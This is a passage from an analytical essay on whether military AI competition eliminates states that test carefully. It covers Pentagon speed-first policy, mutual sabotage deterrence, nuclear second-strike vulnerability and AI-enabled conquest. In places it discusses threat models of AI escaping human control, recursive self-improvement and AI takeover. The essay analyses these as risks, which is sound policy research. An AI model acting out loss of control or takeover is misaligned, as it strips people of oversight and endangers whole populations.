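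Their players are companies, and not every remedy they consider would suit states. Governments can let companies merge, for example, but that option doesn't exist for the great powers. Treaties are a counterpart to commitment devices, which bind a player to its promises. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan applies comparable reasoning directly to the United States and China. Investors normally wait when a project's outcome is very uncertain, since waiting costs little and brings information. Tan argues that the two governments are speeding up instead because each fears that the other will get there first, leaving nothing to wait for.

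Arms races don't always require hostility or uncertainty either. In Fearon's model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), two states arm partly because weapons give them influence over disputed issues, even when nobody attacks. Arming is expensive, so a heavily armed state gets less out of peace and finds war relatively more attractive. Its rival then has to arm more to deter it. This cycle can continue for decades without either state dying, which is roughly the situation the objection describes.

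None of these results requires careful states to disappear, but all of them depend on the modeller's assumptions about how much damage accidents cause and how valuable winning is. Nobody has measured either for military AI.

### What governments say about speed

The United States has been unusually plain about how it weighs these risks. In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that starts from the president's policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. In a passage quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth told commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He wrote that they had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that an AI system does what its users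 intend.

This comes close to officially endorsing cuts to safety. It doesn't specify which tests to skip, and a department can move faster by cutting paperwork. But Hegseth also wanted to manage cycle times and adoption rates as "decisive variables". Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department now measures success by how fast it adopts technology, not by whether the technology is reliable.

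The US Navy has since adopted the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. It does so under the heading of a "Wartime Approach", which means assessing risks as if the country were already at war. The Decoder also reports that daily users of the department's generative AI platform rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Much of this use is office work and is little evidence of how weapons are tested, but the increase gives an idea of how quickly an armed force can change its habits when its leaders want it to.

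GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Hegseth as writing that the military must build on its lead over its adversaries. This fits poorly with the idea that players cut safety mainly when they fall behind. A player that is ahead may fear losing its advantage as much as one that is behind fears defeat, or it may simply want a bigger lead.

In a position paper on military AI submitted to a United Nations arms control conference in December 2021, China urged states, especially major powers, to act prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. Yet its 2019 defence white paper had warned of "technology surprise" and a growing technological gap between China's forces and the most advanced ones. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, China declined to endorse a set of principles for responsible military AI that about sixty countries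 supported. Diplomatic papers are poor evidence of how armies test their weapons, so we can't infer from them whether the Chinese army tests more or less than the American one.

The American position also shows how much depends on judgement. In January 2023 the same department, under President Biden, reissued a directive that required rigorous testing of autonomous weapons under realistic conditions. Three years later the country had the same main rival, but it had a new government with a different view of the race, and the technology had changed. A change of belief can explain the shift in policy, but selection by elimination can't, because no careful state had fallen in the meantime.

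### What can change a government's mind

Governments can revise a belief when they learn something new. In the late 1950s many American officials thought that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States. Satellite photographs helped settle the matter by September 1961, when American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 launchers, far fewer than earlier forecasts. The fear of a missile gap faded, but the United States still went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles, because by then the programme had military and political supporters who did not need the gap to justify it.

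Something similar had happened with the atomic bomb. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. In late 1944 Allied investigators found documents showing that Germany was far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. Information can remove the original reason for a race without stopping the race, so it is most useful before people have other reasons to continue.

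Verification can support an agreement between rivals that don't trust each other. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each side's inspectors watched the other. The ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union cheated on it for years. Software testing is harder to verify than missile numbers because a well-tested copy of a targeting program looks just like an untested one. Rivals would have to exchange test records or let observers attend trials, and armed forces would resist both because they might reveal weaknesses.

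Rivals might do better to share information about their safety practices than about their capabilities. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, two states that discover they are equally capable may compete harder. In the experiment, people who saw a rival play safely were more likely to play safely themselves. A government could therefore publish its testing rules and accident reports while keeping its best systems secret.

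Mearsheimer and Fearon both give reasons why this may help less than hoped. No inspection can show that a rival's next government will be sensible. And if states arm to gain influence over disputed issues, they may keep arming even when each knows exactly what the other wants. To stop, they would need to agree to limit the competition or settle some of the disputes.

Such measures would achieve little if careful states were dying out. The only useful measures would then be those that stop conquest, such as alliances, deterrence and the norm against taking other states by force.

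## Whether advanced AI would make state death common again

Every estimate so far of the speed of elimination uses state death rates from a world without advanced AI. If AI made it easy for strong states to absorb weak ones, those rates would be a poor guide to the next twenty years. But even at the average rate before 1945, which would mean about one of today's 195 states dying each year, elimination would need some 650 years to raise the share of reckless states from half to 90 per cent. For elimination to force states to cut safety while the technology is still taking shape, AI would have to cause conquests on the scale of 1940 year after year, or lead to a single decisive contest.

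### A decisive lead and the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry mainly about the single contest. They distinguish two kinds of advantage. Under "subnuclear dominance", a state has cyber weapons or drones that its rivals can't match, but their nuclear weapons still limit what it can do to them. Under a "strategic monopoly", their nuclear weapons no longer deter it.

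A lead that large could come from what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers. A state might then extend a lead of a few months to one of years. Its rivals would have reason to fear that it would keep control of the resulting AI and subdue them, or lose control of it and make everyone suffer. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rivals to sabotage the project before either happens, by hacking it or, if that fails, by attacking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and hope that the threat will deter states from attempting a recursion.

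Peter Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is one of several sceptical replies. He and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state would lose its programme whether it stopped or was sabotaged, and so might as well carry on. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* adds that MAIM invites miscalculation because it has no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can gain by changing course alone.

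In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that carrying on is harder and riskier than Rehman and colleagues allow, because the state has to spend research money on hardening its data centres and its rivals can escalate beyond sabotage. This answer depends on the rivals' willingness to escalate, which also increases the danger of war. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

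Sabotage could weaken selection for reckless states by giving careful states a way to survive without hurrying. A government that wants another year of testing can try to slow its rival down instead of racing it. But sabotage requires access to the rival's computers or supply chain, and a careful state in the lead would be a target too.

### Disabling a rival's nuclear forces

A nuclear-armed state deters conquest by its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as a second strike. To remove that protection, an attacker would have to destroy almost every submarine, mobile launcher and silo at once, stop the order to retaliate, or shoot down the surviving missiles when they were launched.

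In November 2025 Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours why they expect it to remain very hard to destroy a state's nuclear forces before it can retaliate, even with advanced AI. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Many of the defender's countermeasures, such as netting over roads and decoy launchers, are cheap and don't need advanced AI. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered retaliation even if the government no longer exists.

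The attacker must also be nearly certain of success, though it cannot rehearse the attack. If it has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it has only a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. At 99 per cent each, there is still about a one in ten chance that at least one submarine escapes, possibly carrying 200 warheads.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that the obstacles are mostly a matter of cost. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the engineering and cut the leading state's military hardware costs to about a tenth. That state could then afford radar satellites to detect submarines' wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. He thinks more accurate, less powerful warheads might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions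 to tens of thousands, which would weaken the taboo against striking first.

Pimpale's figures don't fully support this. In his example, the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from 10 million dollars to 100,000, while the missile it has to stop still costs a million. With the tenfold saving he forecasts, the interceptor would cost a million dollars, as much as the missile, and the attacker's interceptors would still have to deal with decoys. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between 49 and 69 per cent of their money on research, development and overheads. If AI did all of that for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production.

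He and the two sceptics disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Winter-Levy accepts that there could be dangerous periods if AI improved faster than states could adapt. A rival would notice a huge satellite network being launched, but it might not notice that the leading state had become much better at analysing data it already collected.

Even a successful method would directly threaten only the nine states that have nuclear weapons and the allies that depend on those states for protection. Most states have survived since 1945 without their own nuclear weapons. A state that can disarm its rivals also may not do so. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to subdue the Soviet Union.

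The fear of losing the ability to retaliate may do harm well before any state can carry out a disarming attack. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to find submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its second strike. Horowitz (2026) concludes that nuclear-armed states with more of this confidence are less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways. Winter-Levy writes that a worried state might, for example, drive its mobile launchers faster or let lower-ranking officers authorise a launch. Both would make its forces harder to disarm but also more prone to accidents.

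### Conquest and occupation with automated forces

A conqueror has to win the war and then govern people who don't want it there. Military planners often assume that an occupation needs about 20 soldiers or police officers for every 1,000 inhabitants. A country of 38 million people would then require 760,000. If machines could do four-fifths of this work, 152,000 would be enough, and far more states could occupy a neighbour.

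*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, points out that soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that a government risks a revolt if it mistreats the population they come from too badly. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and advanced surveillance might let a state stop unrest before it grew. The paper is about governments and their own citizens, but an occupier could use the same tools. If AI did most of the work, an occupier would also depend less on the local population, since it could take land, minerals or energy without needing anyone to pay taxes or work in a factory.

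Nationalist resistance has helped many conquered states to return. An occupier that could suppress it cheaply might keep what it took.

For this to happen, the machines would have to distinguish fighters from civilians, keep working while the enemy jams their signals, and remain superior to whatever the defender uses. None of this is assured. In Ukraine, cheap drones have inflicted heavy losses on whichever army advances, which has so far helped the side holding ground. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and over the Taliban and lost both wars. Those defeats show that better technology does not guarantee political control, but they are weaker evidence about wars fought by machines, because American voters turned against both wars partly over the deaths of American soldiers.

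### Economic growth that leaves others defenceless

One state might also become so much richer than the others that they could no longer defend themselves against it. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Forethought, 2025). Two economies that grow at the same constant rate stay the same size relative to each other, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a small lead can become enormous.

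Suppose an economy's annual growth rate, in per cent, is always one-tenth of its size. A leader of size 100 starts out growing at 10 per cent, and a follower of size 80 at 8 per cent.

| Years | Leader | Follower | Leader's size as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 200 | 133 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 286 | 3.5 |
| 9.9 | 10,000 | 385 | 26 |

Under this rule, the leader's output would become infinite after ten years, so something has to slow its growth before then. How far the leader pulls ahead depends on when that happens. Davidson argues that the leading country could end up with more than 99 per cent of world output, but only if it tried hard to. He leaves aside whether other countries would attack it first.

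Followers may also copy the leader's technology. RAND describes two views, one that early leads in AGI will fade as rivals invest and imitate, and another that a leader could entrench itself for good. One reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects little imitation, because a state whose research is done by AI would have no human researchers to leak its secrets. He thinks even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

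Under more modest estimates, other states would have far longer to respond. A separate RAND model covering 2025 to 2045 suggests that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If that is a yearly difference, a country that embraced them would have an economy about twice as large after twenty years as an initially equal country that did not. That is a large change, but states have survived next to neighbours many times their size. The model also compares economies by how much they use AI agents, not by how well they test them.

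Wealth doesn't translate directly into conquest either. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times larger than North Korea's. They produce 99.9 per cent of the three countries' output, more than Davidson's 99 per cent, but still have very limited influence over what North Korea does. For this route to lead to state death, the richer state would have to use its wealth to get around other states' nuclear weapons, or target states that have none.

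A poorer state is more likely to lose its freedom of action than to disappear. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* considers a future where countries without their own frontier AI (the most capable systems) have almost no leverage left. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* describes the worry that a dominant power may want such a country's land, or a military base there. If the country granted the base but kept its foreign ministry, it would still be alive by Fazal's definition. But if its government could no longer refuse any demand, the definition would leave out most of what had happened, and the measured death rate would be too low.

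### Cyber attack on the state itself

A cyber attack might shut down a country's electricity, banking and communications without anyone crossing its border. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut the power to roughly 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment manually. To destroy a state, the damage would have to spread across many systems, recur faster than people could repair it, and leave the government with no way to strike back.

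Even that would not cause state death, because a country in a blackout still controls its own foreign policy. Someone else would have to take that control, with troops or by forcing a surrender. Cyber attack is therefore more plausible as an aid to one of the other routes. Winter-Levy suggests that it could delay a nuclear response while the attacker hunts for submarines and launchers. Pimpale thinks that attackers are unlikely to take over launch-on-warning systems outright, but that the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws suggests there are ways to confuse them.

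The attacker can't test its malware on the real target, long-term access risks discovery, and the defender can use AI to find and repair the flaws the attacker would exploit. The threat of retaliation is also a deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and that no rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack.

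The danger would increase if governments handed their administration to AI. A hacker who breaks into an electricity company can cut off the power, but one who gained control of the systems that pay officials, command police drones and draft regulations might be able to run the country. States that installed these systems hastily would be easier to take over than states that tested them first, so in this case reckless states would be more likely to die.

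### Competition among AI systems and among states

*Gradual Disempowerment* also claims that states that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation might be at a significant disadvantage against states that hand more power to AI. Governments could hand over that power without any of them wanting to, since each may automate one task at a time to keep up.

Two years earlier, Hendrycks (2023) made the argument more starkly in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He wrote that as AI gets better at making decisions, companies and countries that resist handing decisions over to it "will simply be outcompeted". He argued that AI meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which are again variation, retention and differences in success.

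The population in Hendrycks's argument, however, consists of AI systems. Developers copy successful designs and abandon the others, and many generations can pass within a year. In his example of web browsers, Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser built on the same underlying technology as Chrome, but Microsoft itself survived. As with arms suppliers, buyers' preferences could make reckless designs common even if no state died. The low death rate among states therefore counts against the further claim that countries that resist will disappear, but not against Hendrycks's main worry.

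Neither work measures how large the disadvantage would be. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Giving power to AI is also a different trait from cutting safety measures. One state might automate most of its army and test every system thoroughly, while another might automate very little and do it badly.

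Kulveit and his co-authors also describe one way competition has protected people. Customs that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. If states hardly ever die, a state whose AI serves its people badly may last a long time, because no healthier neighbour will replace it.

### Why one decisive victory is not selection

If one state did gain a strategic monopoly, careful states could disappear within a few years. That would still not be selection in the sense of the race models or the earlier arithmetic, because those depend on many rounds of copying or deaths, and a decisive victory happens only once. Afterwards there may be no independent rivals among which a trait could spread, and the winner could resume its tests immediately because it would have nobody left to race.

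The result would also depend heavily on which state started ahead. Suppose a careful state spends six months on testing and its rival skips the tests. The careful state could start anywhere from 24 months behind to 24 months ahead, with every value equally likely. It wins only if it starts more than six months ahead, which gives it a 37.5 per cent chance. If it skipped the tests too, it would have a 50 per cent chance. In seven contests out of eight, the same state would win whether or not the careful state tested.

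In the eighth contest, though, a state that tests loses its independence. A careful state would run an extra 12.5 per cent risk of destruction in one race, which would take about 300 years to build up under the generous death rates used earlier. So a single contest could select against caution more strongly than centuries of ordinary selection. The record of state deaths contains nothing like such a contest, so it can't remove the reason to hurry for a government that expects one.

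The contest might not take place. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists several things that might follow the first AGI. In one of them, progress hits bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. In another, AI that doesn't share human aims takes over, and no state wins.

### When the reckless state destroys itself

Cutting corners on safety could also destroy a state, either because its weapons fail in a war or because it loses control of the AI that runs its power grid and police. If reckless states died from such failures more often than careful states died from their caution, the surviving states would be more careful on average.

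In the contest just described, the reckless state wins 62.5 per cent of the time. If its untested system then fails so badly that the careful state wins after all in more than 20 per cent of those victories, the careful state is more likely to survive. Nobody knows the true failure rate, but the example shows that when a contest is decisive enough to make caution dangerous, recklessness can be just as dangerous.

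This depends on the accident harming only the reckless state. If that state's AI escapes control and destroys both countries, the accident gives neither state a selective advantage, and the careful state still survives only in the 37.5 per cent of cases where it wins the race, however likely the accident is.

Many of the worst AI accidents that people fear would be shared in this way. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to alarm even allies, because a loss of control would threaten them too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that a loss of control would become deadlier if armies deploy AI weapons without sufficient control over them.

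Other accidents harm both the state responsible and some other countries. The Chernobyl disaster did most of its damage in the Soviet Union, but fallout reached much of Europe, and some Welsh farmers faced restrictions on selling sheep until 2012. When foreigners suffer part of the damage, the reckless state has less reason to be careful, and its neighbours have a stronger motive to interfere.

Rivals could penalize a state whose recklessness endangers everyone if they sabotaged only projects that ignored agreed precautions. MAIM partly works like this, since Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully autonomous AI research as off limits to every state. But governments might sabotage a rival because it is ahead, and a project that spends longer on testing gives them more time to do it.

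### Signs of a rising death rate

At the rate of conquest since 1945, about one state should die by violence every thirty years. If conquests are independent, two would happen in the same decade by chance about 4 per cent of the time, and three about 0.5 per cent of the time. Three conquests in a decade would therefore be good evidence that the old rate no longer applies. Showing that AI was responsible would also require evidence that it let the conquerors do something they couldn't have done before.

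Some warning signs would appear before state deaths became common. The land seizures in Altman's data often involve places without a garrison, so the seizure of a defended city would be a bad sign. Another would be an occupier controlling a hostile population for several years with a small fraction of the usual troops, especially if the resistance faded. Treaties might also begin to give one state a veto over another's alliances in return for access to AI.

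In the nuclear case, observers could watch for networks of radar satellites over the oceans, large numbers of interceptors in orbit, and threatened states that build more warheads or prepare to launch on warning. These would show that governments had begun, rightly or wrongly, to doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Better analysis of existing intelligence would not produce such visible signs.

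A higher death rate would not show that careful states were the ones dying unless test records also became available for the conquered states and similar survivors.
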